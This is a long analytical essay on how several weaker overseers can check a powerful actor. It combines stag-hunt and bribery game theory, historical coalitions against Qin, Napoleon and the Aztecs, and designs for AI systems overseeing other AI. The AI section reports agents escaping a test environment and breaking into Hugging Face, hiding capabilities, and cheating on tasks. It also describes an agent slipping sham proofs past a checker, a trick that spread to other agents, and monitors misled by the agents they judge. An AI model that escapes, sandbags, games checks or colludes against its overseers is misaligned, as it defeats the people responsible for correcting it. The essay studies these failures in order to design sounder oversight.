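# Using several overseers to check a powerful actor: divide and rule, collusion, and designs for AI overseers

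## What it takes for several overseers to check one powerful actor

In oversight by several parties, a number of weaker bodies watch one stronger party, the actor, and can stop it only if enough of them act together. The actor may be a state, a ruler, a firm or an AI system. Its overseers may be allied states, courts, auditors, regulators or, more recently, other AI systems, and each can raise an alarm or withhold consent. The actor usually responds with divide and rule, using favours, threats, secrecy or doubt to keep the overseers from acting together.

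Suppose a chemical company wants to start up a plant with faulty pressure valves. An outside auditor, the insurer's engineer and a state inspector all know about the valves. The company can ignore one or two complaints, but three would force it to make repairs. The alarm threshold, meaning the number of overseers that must object before the actor has to stop, is three. Each overseer would be better off if all three complained, since an explosion would ruin them as well as the neighbourhood. But an overseer who complains alone loses the company's goodwill and gains nothing.

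The table expresses this in points. The figures come from a laboratory game with three equally powerful players in *Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality* (Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues, 2024). The story about valves was added to illustrate them.

| One overseer's choice | Neither of the others objects | One of the others objects | Both of the others object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 40 | 50 | 110 |
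| Stay silent | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Two outcomes are stable (Nash equilibria), meaning no overseer gains by changing its own choice while the others keep to theirs. In one, all three object, and any overseer who fell silent would drop from 110 to 60. In the other, all three are silent, and any overseer who spoke up would drop from 60 to 40. Mixed outcomes tend to be unstable. When two object and one does not, each objector would do better to fall silent, and the silent one would do better to object.

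### Stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* about hunters who can bring down a deer only if everyone stays at their post, while any of them can catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) contrasts it with the better-known prisoner's dilemma. In his version of the dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does, but a player who defects while the other cooperates gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is not stable even between people who trust each other completely. In a stag hunt, the best choice depends on what a player believes the others will do, so a player who is sure the others will cooperate has no reason to defect.

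Legal writers have tended to miss the difference between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. McAdams (2009), in *Beyond the Prisoners' Dilemma*, recalls the legal scholar Ian Ayres's complaint, made almost twenty years earlier, that law review articles endlessly restate the prisoner's dilemma and seldom go on to even the simplest other games. The difference matters for oversight because it determines which remedies could work. Overseers in a prisoner's dilemma need different payoffs, such as a penalty for keeping quiet. If they are in a stag hunt, they need assurance that the others will act too, and the powerful actor may be able to stop them just by spreading a rumour that undermines it.

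Which game the overseers are in depends a good deal on the alarm threshold. If every overseer must object, none of them can benefit from the repaired plant without complaining. If one or two objections are enough, each overseer can hope that someone else will take the trouble to object, which brings back some of the temptation of the prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition has the opposite effect. Skyrms takes the dilemma above and supposes that after each round there is a 60 per cent chance of another, so that a match lasts two and a half rounds on average. He allows two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then always defect. Two retaliators earn 7.5 each, and two permanent defectors earn 5 each. When a permanent defector meets a retaliator, the defector earns 7 and the retaliator earns 4. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt. Repetition has removed the incentive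 to cheat a reliable partner, but a player must still judge whether the partner is reliable. On these figures, a player should retaliate rather than always defect only if the chance that the other will do the same is at least two in three.

We can also calculate how much trust the three overseers need to reach the good outcome. An overseer who thinks each of the others will independently object with probability *p* expects 40 + 20*p* + 50*p*² points from objecting, which exceeds the safe 60 once *p* is above about 46 per cent. Skyrms' two-person stag hunt requires more trust. The deer is worth 4, the hare 3 and a failed deer hunt nothing, so a hunter must be 75 per cent sure of his partner. If the payoffs stay the same and everyone must take part, each hunter must be about 87 per cent sure of each of the others in a party of three, and about 97 per cent in a party of ten. Adding overseers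 to a scheme that requires unanimity therefore makes it weaker. Hume noticed this problem when he wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot.

Silence is also the easier habit to fall into. Skyrms reports that when a large population plays the stag hunt repeatedly, with people copying whatever works best and occasionally making mistakes, it spends almost all its time hunting hare. He found two conditions that partly help. If one central figure deals with everybody and rarely changes course, the group hunts stag about half the time, but when that figure switches to hare, the rest probably follow within two rounds. A powerful actor would presumably notice who the central figure was. If players can instead learn whom to deal with faster than they change their own strategy, the stag hunters find each other and do well. Official overseers can seldom choose whom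 they deal with, because somebody else appoints their colleagues.

### Inequality and distrust

So far the three overseers have been equals. Suppose instead that repairing the plant after a joint complaint is worth 130 points each to the auditor and the engineer but only 70 to the inspector. The total is the same as before, and all three still prefer success to silence. But the inspector now has to be about 73 per cent sure that each of the others will object before objecting makes sense, up from 46, while the other two need to be only 41 per cent sure. Their greater willingness to object does not make up for the inspector's reluctance, because the complaint needs all three. They also know that the inspector gains less, which gives them a reason to doubt that the inspector will object, and this in turn gives the inspector a reason to doubt them.

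Rosokha and colleagues tested something close to this on 288 people. Players who cooperated split the gains in proportion to their power, and after each round they could spend points to gain power for the next. In half the treatments, existing power multiplied the effect of that spending, so whoever was ahead tended to stay ahead. Among people deciding alone, this entrenched advantage lowered cooperation by about 22 percentage points over all rounds, after adjusting for the players' backgrounds and the history of play. The reason may be that, under the study's payoff formula, a player with less than roughly a tenth of the power gains nothing from cooperating, even when the others are certain to cooperate.

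Players rarely recovered from mutual defection. After a round of it they defected again 97 per cent of the time, whereas after full cooperation they cooperated again only 81 per cent of the time. No outsider in this game was trying to divide the players, so the results show how fragile the group was on its own and don't measure how much worse a determined actor could make it.

In another laboratory experiment, reported in *Does increasing inequality threaten social stability?* (Barr, Hochleitner and Sonderegger, 2024), two groups interacted repeatedly. Both gained by coordinating, but coordination left one better off than the other. Widening that gap made coordination less stable, and the disadvantaged group was the first to stop coordinating. Similarly, in the theoretical model in *Stag hunt contests and alliance formation*, whether unequal parties can hold an alliance together in a conflict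 depends on how they divide the prize if they win.

An overseer may also be confident that the others will object and still worry about what they will do with the power that the actor loses. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models an authoritarian government in which three agents share the spoils of office, and any one or two of them can start a fight to remove the rest. Sometimes two fight while the third stays out, and sometimes two join forces even though each foresees that they will turn on each other after winning. Partners can therefore act together while expecting betrayal, at least when the immediate gain is large enough, so a design for joint oversight may not need to make the overseers friends.

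A powerful actor can exploit all of these weak points. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) adds an outsider to both the stag hunt and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The outsider will suffer if the players cooperate, and can sabotage their communications, bribe them or penalise them.

### Four ways the check can fail

Division is only one reason the valves might go unrepaired. All the failures are easy to mistake for one another from outside, because in each of them no effective alarm goes off.

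- The actor splits the overseers: the company tells the inspector that the other two are satisfied, and the inspector, expecting to stand alone, keeps quiet.
- One overseer colludes with the actor: the engineer takes a secret payment to certify valves that the engineer knows to be faulty.
- The overseers collude among themselves: all three agree to skip the site visit, copy out last year's report and collect their fees.
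- The overseers share an error: all three test the valves with the same model of gauge, which has a defect, and each of them honestly passes the plant.

Unlike collusion with the actor, splitting doesn't require any overseer to act dishonestly. The inspector in the first example made a reasonable choice based on bad information. Shared error requires no agreement of any kind, so an investigator who looks for secret messages or payments will find nothing, no matter how badly the check has failed.

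The remedies for the company's lie and for collusion conflict. If the overseers can talk in private, the inspector can find out what the other two really think, and the lie stops working, but the overseers can also agree to skip the visit. Keeping them apart makes that agreement harder but the lie easier. Neither measure fixes the problem with the gauge. The obvious remedy for that is to have the overseers use different instruments.

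### Why AI systems might oversee other AI systems

The question has become practical because AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are difficult for people to watch. Meaningful oversight means monitoring an agent in real time and overriding it when necessary, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that this is hard when agents act at superhuman speed and scale, including where many agents interact. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human supervision also scales badly when the agent works outside the reviewer's field.

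Volume is the easiest of the three to illustrate. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped the company's testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and about 1.2 million file fragments on a message board that nobody had authorised. The investigators used AI systems to do much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000.

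Companies already do this routinely in some settings. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that reviews the work of the company's internal coding agents after each session and passes suspicious cases to people. More ambitious schemes, designed to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors, are less advanced. This field is known as scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such a scheme in production.

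AI overseers have their own weaknesses. Hall and Thompson tested several models on logs that human reviewers had already labelled. With the models set to flag no more than 5 per cent of innocent logs, the best one caught nearly all the cases of agents cheating on their tasks and around 80 per cent of those in which an agent hid what it could do. That is useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but much less useful for catching every case, since 5 per cent of a million innocent logs is 50,000 false alarms. The Hugging Face investigators reported that the model GPT-5.6 Sol, when reading a transcript, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was supposed to be judging. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that an AI monitor faces the same risks as the agents it monitors, which is one argument for having several monitors. If they are copies of one model, though, the same transcript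 is likely to mislead them all in the same way.

The powerful actor may be the company that runs the AI system rather than the system itself. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined OpenAI's agents over six days on the company's premises, and had to ask it to raise the limits on how much text their AI tools could process. According to the copy of the report published by METR (2026), the research organisation where two of the three work, OpenAI also redacted some quantitative detail to protect its intellectual property. The investigators wrote that, except where they said otherwise, the company had redacted nothing further that mattered to their conclusions. Even so, a firm in that position can decide what its overseers see and for how long, and an overseer built to resist a misbehaving agent may have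 no defence against the firm that runs both.

Overseers that can resist either kind of actor have to be able to find each other and agree, but they can also abuse that ability. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which both happened. Researchers set 100 AI agents to prove mathematical problems and gave them a shared library, a public board and private messages. One agent found a way to get sham proofs past the checker, and the trick spread to others through the library and the messages. Other agents examined the suspicious proofs, warned their colleagues and filed complaints. Researchers disagree about whether far more capable AI overseers would use such channels mainly to warn or to conspire. Anyone designing a system of oversight, whether its members are people, institutions or machines, has to ask whether overseers can be united enough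 to resist the actor and still be unable to conspire against the people they serve.

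## The historical record of coalitions against a dominant power

Relations between states supply the longest record of weaker parties trying to check a stronger one. Scholars of international relations say that states balance when they ally or arm themselves against a rising power, and bandwagon when they side with it for a share of its gains or in the hope that it will spare them. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states tend to balance, since each wants to survive and none has a higher authority to appeal to. If he was right, a would-be conqueror should repeatedly face opposing alliances, and divide and rule should seldom work.

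### How often states balance

The broadest test of Waltz's idea went against it. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) found no general tendency toward balance in eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years of international politics. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) write in *The Balance of Power in World History* that scholars had developed the theory to explain modern Europe, so European evidence could not show that it held anywhere else. The team therefore looked at Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

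Kaufman and colleagues counted a state as balancing only if it was trying to stop whichever power might come to dominate the whole system. A small kingdom that sided with a rising empire against a hated neighbour was therefore bandwagoning, even if its motives were defensive. Balancing could include a state's own efforts, such as copying the leading power's army or methods of administration, as well as its alliances. They also studied what states did separately from how the contest ended, because a coalition can try hard and still lose. In their cases, one state repeatedly came to dominate.

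In Europe, by contrast, states frequently allied against a power that threatened to dominate the continent, according to Levy and Thompson's (2010) study of the last five centuries of coalitions, *Balancing on Land and at Sea*. Such coalitions were much rarer in the wider contest among sea powers. The stronger the leading sea power was, the fewer and smaller they were, and other states allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because a sea power mainly wants access to markets, while a land power may want its neighbours' territory. On this account, states resist a strong state when they might lose something to it, and its strength alone may provoke very little resistance.

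These findings conflict less than they appear to. Levy and Thompson measured how often coalitions form, while the 2007 project also covered whether coalitions kept any state from dominating. Europe may also have been unusually lucky. Kaufman and colleagues cite an older argument that its balance of power survived because new powers from the edges, above all Russia and the United States, kept entering the contest.

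Even the European record is disputed. The historian Paul Schroeder argued that threatened states there had often hidden from the conflict or joined the stronger side. In *Correspondence* (1995), critics said he made conceptual mistakes but accepted his evidence that states, taken together, do not balance. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a blog post announcing a review of four books on the subject, reports that the strong versions of the theory are untenable given the evidence. A weak version might be tenable if it drops the claim that balancing produces a balance. Similarly, when several overseers are meant to check a powerful actor, some will probably resist, but their resistance may not be enough.

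### Qin and its six rivals

*Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) dates ancient China's system of competing states from 656 BC, when the state of Qi led an alliance that stopped the southern state of Chu from expanding northward. For more than three centuries, every state that came close to dominating the others failed, some because they overreached and some because rivals combined against them. Then Qin, a state on the western edge that had spent most of this period on the defensive, conquered the rest one at a time and founded a single empire in 221 BC.

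Beginning in 356 BC, Qin introduced conscription, gave land to every registered man and taxed nearly everything he produced above subsistence, and extended its administration to individual households. Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving a great power before that year, and 51 of the 95 after it.

Qin threatened the states of Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao. From the 330s BC some diplomats urged the six to unite, a strategy known as *hezong*, and Qin responded with *lianheng*, which Hui translates as divide and conquer. Conflicts among the six helped Qin do this. They fought each other in 27 of those 95 wars, usually over land, and Qin often invaded one of them while that state's army was busy elsewhere. Qi was also stronger than Qin until 288 BC, so rulers who worried about both could not easily tell which was the greater danger.

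Qin also worked to divide and weaken its rivals. In 312 BC it faced an alliance of Qi and Chu, each of them stronger than Qin. It promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory if he would break with Qi. (A *li* is about a third of a mile, and historians disagree about whether the figure was a length or an area.) The king accepted, but Qin gave him only six *li*. Enraged, he attacked Qin twice and lost 600 *li* of his own land, while Qi did nothing to help. In 279 BC Qin asked Zhao for peace so that it could invade Chu without an enemy behind it, and Zhao agreed. Qin attacked Zhao 17 years later. After two years of indecisive fighting, it bribed officials at the Zhao court to have the commander-in-chief dismissed. Zhao's army suffered a crushing defeat in 260 BC.

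Hui counts only eight allied responses to Qin's 51 wars of expansion. Qin defeated or dissolved five of these alliances. The other three beat Qin, but their victories were too small to have a lasting effect. Qi Haixia, in *Balancing in Ancient China*, also lists eight coalitions against Qin but classes four as successful. She compares them with three earlier or contemporary coalitions against Wei and Qi, all of which succeeded.

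| Date (BC) | Target | Joined | Stayed out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | Wei | Qi, Chu, Qin, Zhao | Han, Yan | Success |
| 342 | Wei | Qi, Han, Zhao, Qin | Chu, Yan | Success |
| 318 | Qin | Wei, Han, Zhao; Yan and Chu without troops | Qi | Failure |
| 298–296 | Qin | Qi, Han, Wei | Zhao, Chu, Yan | Success |
| 294–286 | Qin | Han, Wei | Qi, Zhao, Chu, Yan | Failure |
| 287 | Qin | Qi, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | Chu | Success |
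| 284 | Qi | Qin, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | Chu | Success |
| 274 | Qin | Qi, Wei | Han, Zhao, Yan, Chu | Failure |
| 259–257 | Qin | Chu, Wei, Zhao | Han, Yan, Qi | Success |
| 247 | Qin | Wei, Chu, Han, Yan, Zhao | Qi | Success |
| 241 | Qin | Chu, Zhao, Wei, Han, Yan | Qi | Failure |

Qin's six rivals never all acted together. Wei, which lay close to Qin, joined every coalition against it. Qi, at the far eastern end of the system, joined three, none of them after 274 BC.

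Qi Haixia argues that the coalitions against Wei and Qi worked because those two states broke the one rule that was still respected, that no state should annex all of another major power. Taking cities from a defeated enemy was acceptable. Qin kept to the rule while it was growing and took territory gradually, so its neighbours punished it lightly. She adds that Qin later befriended distant states while attacking nearby ones, which kept Qi and Chu from sensing the danger.

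Her own table only partly supports this. It records a violent attempt to annex a large state before all three coalitions against Wei and Qi, but also before two of the coalitions against Qin, in 274 and 259–257 BC. One of those two succeeded, as did three of the six that formed against Qin without such a provocation. Breaking the rule therefore seems to have made no difference to the chances of a coalition against Qin, although eight cases are too few to be confident either way.

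The membership of the coalitions suggests another explanation. Qin belonged to all three of the coalitions that brought down Wei and Qi. According to Hui, it deliberately turned the movement for a common front against its strongest rival, and it stood out as the chief threat only after the state of Qi was ruined in 284 BC. By then the other states were much weaker, and Qi, which had been the natural leader of any resistance, withdrew into neutrality. Kaufman and colleagues describe the general danger that states combining against one dominant power may clear the way for the next.

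The alarm threshold was also rising. It depended here on military strength, so each time Qin took territory, more of the remaining states had to resist together. Qin killed many captured soldiers so that the losers could not recover. By 257 BC it held about half the land in the system, and on paper the other six states combined no longer matched it. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through these years, thought that a state joining the coalition against Qin would wear itself out rescuing neighbours who were already lost.

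He may have despaired too early. In 247 BC an alliance under the sole command of a general from Wei drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him and the alliance dissolved. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after this. When Qin began its final campaigns in 236 BC, its strategist Li Si warned that the other states might still unite if Qin moved slowly. Qin paid more bribes while its armies attacked, and each state fought alone.

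### The coalitions against Napoleon

France came close to repeating Qin's success. Historians usually count seven coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France between 1792 and 1815. The first five failed. The sixth forced Napoleon from power in 1814, and the seventh defeated him for the last time at Waterloo a year later.

Researchers disagree about what broke up the early coalitions against France. The political scientists Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo argued that Napoleon made staying out tolerable by combining severe threats with rewards for states that did so. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, replies that most members left because France had beaten them. He lists ten departures and attributes eight to defeat, invasion, occupation or the threat of invasion. He attributes the other two to a dispute over Poland and to the hostility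 of Tsar Paul of Russia toward Britain. He writes that France gave Spain a choice between joining and dying.

Whiteneck's chronology needs checking (he puts Austerlitz in 1806 and has Prussia at war in 1809, when it was neutral), and Prussia in particular fits his argument badly. It was still neutral when France defeated the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz in December 1805. Later that month it agreed to take Hanover, which belonged to the British king, as a reward from Napoleon. By the following summer Napoleon was offering Hanover back to Britain. Prussia then went to war against France, but Austria was already out of the war and Prussia's Russian ally was too far away to help. France destroyed the Prussian army at Jena in October 1806. Russia lost at Friedland the next year and made peace. Napoleon won these campaigns mainly by force, but force was so effective partly because he could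 use it on one or two opponents at a time.

Britain was the one coalition member that never gave up for long. By Whiteneck's figures, it was at war with France for 22 years of the period, compared with 13½ for Russia, 13 for Austria and 8 for Prussia. It could hold out because the Channel and its navy protected it. It paid its allies £9.5 million between 1793 and 1802 and £23.25 million between 1803 and 1812. From 1808 it also kept an army in Portugal and Spain, which answered the complaint that it paid others to do its fighting. It wanted no territory on the continent, so its partners had less reason to fear what it would do after a victory.

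Whiteneck models Britain's effect as a small game in which France can threaten a power such as Austria. France prefers to do so in both versions of the game. Austria ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and the outcomes of its two choices under a French threat rank as follows.

| Austria's choice under a French threat | Without British leadership | With British leadership |
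|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the coalition | 2 | 1 |
| Join the coalition | 1 | 4 |

In the game, British money and troops change joining the coalition from Austria's worst outcome to its best. Whiteneck chose the rankings to fit his reading of the period, so the game explains his claim but doesn't test it. His distinction between help that Britain promised and help that it delivered is still useful, because hunters in a stag hunt need assurance that the others will cooperate, and an ally that has already spent the money is easier to believe.

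The sixth coalition also benefited from Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812. He took about 600,000 men, half of them supplied by allies, and lost most of them. Prussia changed sides early in 1813, Austria followed in August, and the German states that had served France deserted it around the time of the battle of Leipzig in October. The coalition members still distrusted each other, and any of them might have accepted a separate peace. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia each promised to provide 150,000 men and not to make peace alone. Britain also promised £5 million. Napoleon abdicated within weeks.

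Some scholars conclude that overexpansion defeated Napoleon and that the coalition only benefited from it. Hui considers this too simple, because anyone who wants to rule everybody eventually has to attack neutrals and friends, and success depends on attacking them in an order that keeps the rest from intervening. Napoleon was in a worse position to do this than Qin. His revolutionary state alarmed every monarchy in Europe from the start. He also depended on conquered countries for soldiers, so he could not cripple them as Qin had crippled its rivals, and Prussia and Austria were able to rebuild their armies and turn on him. Qi Haixia puts more weight on the fact that no Chinese state played the role Britain did in Europe. The state of Qi was strong and sheltered enough to do so, but was unwilling after 284 BC.

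### Conquest through local allies

States that help a conqueror may believe they are balancing against a dominant power. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, the dominant power was the Aztec Triple Alliance, which took tribute from much of the region and had hemmed in the independent state of Tlaxcala. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards, failed to destroy them, and then joined them. For Tlaxcala, the alliance was a way to resist a longtime enemy with the help of a small foreign force. Cortés reported to his king that he had been pleased to find the Tlaxcalans and the Aztecs at odds, and that he had let each side think he favored it.

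Texcoco, a member of the Triple Alliance, had recently split over who should rule the city, and some of its nobles also joined Cortés. By the time the Aztec capital fell in August 1521, the besiegers included fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local troops. The alliances were only part of the cause, because smallpox had already killed many of the defenders, including a ruler. Tlaxcala received privileges that lasted for generations, but other allies did less well. In 1560 the town council of Huejotzingo wrote to Philip II to protest that he was heavily taxing a people who had helped Cortés from the beginning. Spain ruled Mexico for three hundred years, an outcome the Tlaxcalans had little reason to expect in 1519.

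In 1780 the Marathas, a confederacy that held much of western and central India, formed a coalition with Mysore and Hyderabad against the East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor-general, returned a disputed district to the ruler of Hyderabad and paid the Maratha ruler of Nagpur to hold back. In 1782 he made a separate peace with the Marathas, and Mysore fought on alone until 1784. When the Company attacked Mysore again in the 1790s, Hyderabad and the Marathas fought on its side. In 1799 the Marathas stayed out while the Company, again with Hyderabad, killed Mysore's ruler and broke up his state. The Company's next major war, in 1803, was against the Marathas. Holkar, one of their leading princes, stayed out until the others had lost, and then fought alone.

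Hastings split the coalition by coming to terms separately with two of its three members. Later events also followed the usual pattern, in which a beneficiary or bystander in one round becomes the victim in a later one. A separate body of theory addresses why a bystander would wait when it can see this coming. In India, part of the reason was that the Marathas and Mysore had been at war with each other for much of the previous twenty years, and each had good reason to see the other as the more immediate danger.

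### Salami tactics in Hungary

An actor can also divide the members of a single government. Writers usually credit the phrase "salami tactics" to Mátyás Rákosi, the leader of Hungary's Communists after the Second World War, who was said to have cut away his opponents slice by slice. In the free election of November 1945, his party won 17 per cent of the vote and the Smallholders, a broad, mainly rural party, won 57 per cent. The Soviet army occupied the country, and under Soviet pressure the Smallholders governed in a coalition that gave the Communists the interior ministry, which controlled the police.

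In March 1946 Hungary's Communists, Social Democrats and National Peasant Party jointly demanded that the Smallholders expel their "reactionary" members. The Smallholders expelled about twenty deputies. Early in 1947 the police announced that they had uncovered a conspiracy, and Soviet forces arrested the Smallholders' general secretary, Béla Kovács. The prime minister, Ferenc Nagy, resigned that May while he was abroad. In June 1948 the Social Democrats, who had joined in the 1946 demand, had to merge with the Communists after a purge of their own leaders.

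At each step the Smallholders could tell themselves that twenty deputies, or one official, were not worth a crisis. Each step also removed some of the people most likely to object to the next. Qin had used the same method with territory. But the Smallholders were not free to refuse, because a refusal in 1946 might have brought Soviet intervention. If so, taking power gradually made things easier for Rákosi but did not decide the outcome. Hungary clearly shows how an actor can keep each demand too small to unite its opponents, but it is much weaker evidence that the method would work without the threat of an army.

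### From states to appointed overseers

We cannot estimate from these cases how often divide and rule succeeds. People remember Qin and Cortés because they won, and historians cannot count the actors who never tried because they expected a coalition to oppose them. This makes checks look weaker than they are. A list of coalitions has the opposite bias, because it leaves out every occasion when no coalition formed. Qi Haixia's table suggests that a coalition against Qin had an even chance of success, but her four successes amount to only about one in thirteen of Hui's 51 wars. Evaluating overseers only on the alarms they raised would introduce the same bias, because it would leave out the threats they missed.

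Hindsight also distorts these stories. Someone who watched five states bring down Qi in 284 BC would have seen more than 350 years of evidence that the Chinese system corrected itself, and would probably have admired Qin for taking part. The Tlaxcalans' choice looks foolish only if we assume they could foresee an empire run from across an ocean. In most of these cases, the weaker parties knew that someone was dangerous but not who. Appointed overseers have an advantage because they are told whom to watch.

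Overseers differ from states in other ways that should make joint resistance easier. Qin's rivals spent much of their strength seizing territory from one another, but an inspector gains no territory when an auditor is defeated. An inspector can also stop a plant from opening by withholding a signature, without having to win a battle, and the number of signatures required is fixed in advance. On these points the historical record probably makes overseers' prospects look worse than they are, and later arguments that use colonial conquest as an analogy for AI have the same problem.

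The largest difference between overseers and a coalition of states is that overseers have a superior. A legislature or a board can punish overseers who stay silent, forbid separate deals and share out the burden of objecting, while Britain had to arrange all of this with subsidies and a treaty. But the actor can also try to influence the superior. The generals who held Qin back in 260 and 247 BC were appointed, had clear orders and answered to a king. Qin could not beat either general in battle, so it bribed people at court, and the kings dismissed both generals.

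## How offers and threats break up a group of overseers

Qin divided its rivals with false promises, bribes and truces. Posner and colleagues argue that people use "divide and conquer" loosely for tactics like these, which look similar but work in different ways. They distinguish between sabotaging communication, offering bribes and imposing penalties, in both stag hunts and repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

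### Rumours, bribes and penalties

The three overseers of the chemical plant show how the tactics differ. Each gets 60 points for staying silent, 110 for a joint complaint and at most 50 for a failed one, so each needs to be about 46 per cent sure that each of the others will complain before doing so. A rumour that lowers this confidence to 40 per cent would silence all three without changing anyone's payoffs.

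Suppose the company instead offers 20 points to any overseer who keeps quiet. Each overseer now has to be about 72 per cent sure that each of the others will object before objecting makes sense. If the offer works, the company gives away 60 points. A threat to take 20 points from anyone who joins a failed complaint raises the required confidence only to about 63 per cent. But if the threat works, nobody objects, and the company never has to carry it out.

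The company can do even better by paying only one person. If it pays the engineer slightly more than 50 points, the engineer does best by staying silent, whatever the others do. The auditor and the inspector can then get at most 50 points from objecting, so they stay silent without being paid. A successful complaint would have left each of the three 50 points better off, or 150 in total, so the company has prevented it for about a third of what it was worth to them.

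Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can be even more fragile. In Skyrms' example, cheating a partner who retaliates earns only half a point less than cooperating, so an outsider could make cheating worthwhile with a single payment of slightly more than half a point to whoever cheats first. The outsider could instead shorten the relationship. If the chance of another round drops from 60 per cent to below 50, even players who trust each other have no reason to cooperate. A company with a say in how often its overseers change posts may therefore be able to break up their cooperation without paying anyone.

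Dividing a group is sometimes good for everyone else. Posner and colleagues apply their analysis to fields including labour law, bankruptcy, the separation of powers and antitrust law, and discuss both when the tactics help society and how policymakers can combat them. A competition authority, for example, tries to divide firms that fix prices together by promising leniency to the first one to confess. Overseers who collude against the people they serve resemble such a cartel, and a rule that protects overseers from every kind of division would also protect them when they collude.

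### The victim and the beneficiary

In the valve example, the overseers start with a common interest, and the company works to weaken it. The political scientist Barry Weingast described a game in which the powerful actor prevents a common interest from arising by choosing whom to attack and whom to reward. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) uses a version with a leader and two other players, A and B.

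The leader can leave players A and B alone, attack both, or attack only one. Each victim loses 6 points, but the leader gains only 3 of them because confiscation destroys the rest. If the leader attacks only one player, it gives 1 of its 3 points to the other, the beneficiary. A and B then decide at the same time whether to challenge the leader. A player who challenges loses points whether or not the challenge succeeds. The attack fails only if both challenge.

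The table shows what happens when the leader attacks A and rewards B, assuming a player gives up 1 point to challenge. The figures are gains and losses compared with a round in which the leader leaves both players alone.

| Who challenges | A, the victim | B, the beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −6 | +1 |
| Only A | −7 | +1 |
| Only B | −6 | 0 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

Whatever A does, B does better by staying quiet. A can work this out and has no reason to lose a point on a challenge that will fail. The leader keeps 2 points, B gets 1 and A loses 6, so together the three are 3 points worse off.

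An attack on both players could bring the leader 6 points, but it is riskier. A and B would then be in a stag hunt, where each loses 6 by giving in and only 1 if they resist together. Each should challenge if there is more than a one in six chance that the other will. The leader gives up 4 points by attacking only one player and sharing the proceeds, but no longer has to worry about joint resistance.

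If the game lasts a single round and the players care only about their own points, it has three stable outcomes. The leader attacks both players and they fail to resist together, or it attacks only A, or it attacks only B. Attacking neither is not stable. Letting the players talk does not help, because B has no reason to keep a promise to challenge. A would gain 5 points from joint resistance, and B would need only a little over 2 to take part. A could therefore outbid the leader if the two players could sign an enforceable contract, but the game doesn't allow one, and it is hard to imagine an inspector and an auditor signing one in real life.

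### How repetition helps both sides

Weingast hoped repetition would lead B to help A today, because B might expect to need A's help tomorrow. Suppose everyone expects that if B stands aside now, the leader will attack B in every later round and A will refuse to help. B gains 2 points today by standing aside but loses 6 points in each later round. B then does better by helping A if the chance of another round is always above one in four.

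However, this only works if the leader attacks a beneficiary who has stood aside, which a sensible leader would not do. Cason and Mui point out that repetition is a "two-edged sword" because leaders can also base their choices on the past. The leader can keep attacking A and rewarding B while B stays quiet, and switch to attacking B as soon as B challenges.

With a 60 per cent chance of another round, a beneficiary who always stays quiet can expect 2.5 points in total. If B challenges alongside A, and A then refuses to return the favour, B can expect to lose about 10 points: 1 for the challenge and 6 in each later round, with an average of 1.5 later rounds. The reward of 1 point per round is therefore a small part of what keeps B quiet.

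The threat can even deter a beneficiary who wants the leader to fail from resisting. Some people will give up money to stop behaviour they find unjust, and if B is one of them, joint resistance becomes possible even in a single round. But B cannot tell whether A is one too. In the strategy that Cason and Mui describe, the leader stops attacking after A and B have jointly resisted an attack on A and then one on B. If A cares only about A's own points, the second joint resistance never happens and B remains the victim. As in a stag hunt, B's decision therefore depends more on B's best guess about A than on B's own principles.

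One remedy is to keep the leader from learning whom to punish. In a laboratory experiment, Cason and Mui randomly reassigned the labels A and B each round, so the leader could not tell which of the two had challenged it while receiving a reward. Beneficiaries resisted more often under this rule. The rule would be hard to copy exactly outside the laboratory, since a company knows which auditor it has given a lucrative contract. Overseers in long-term posts would need some way to hide how each of them voted.

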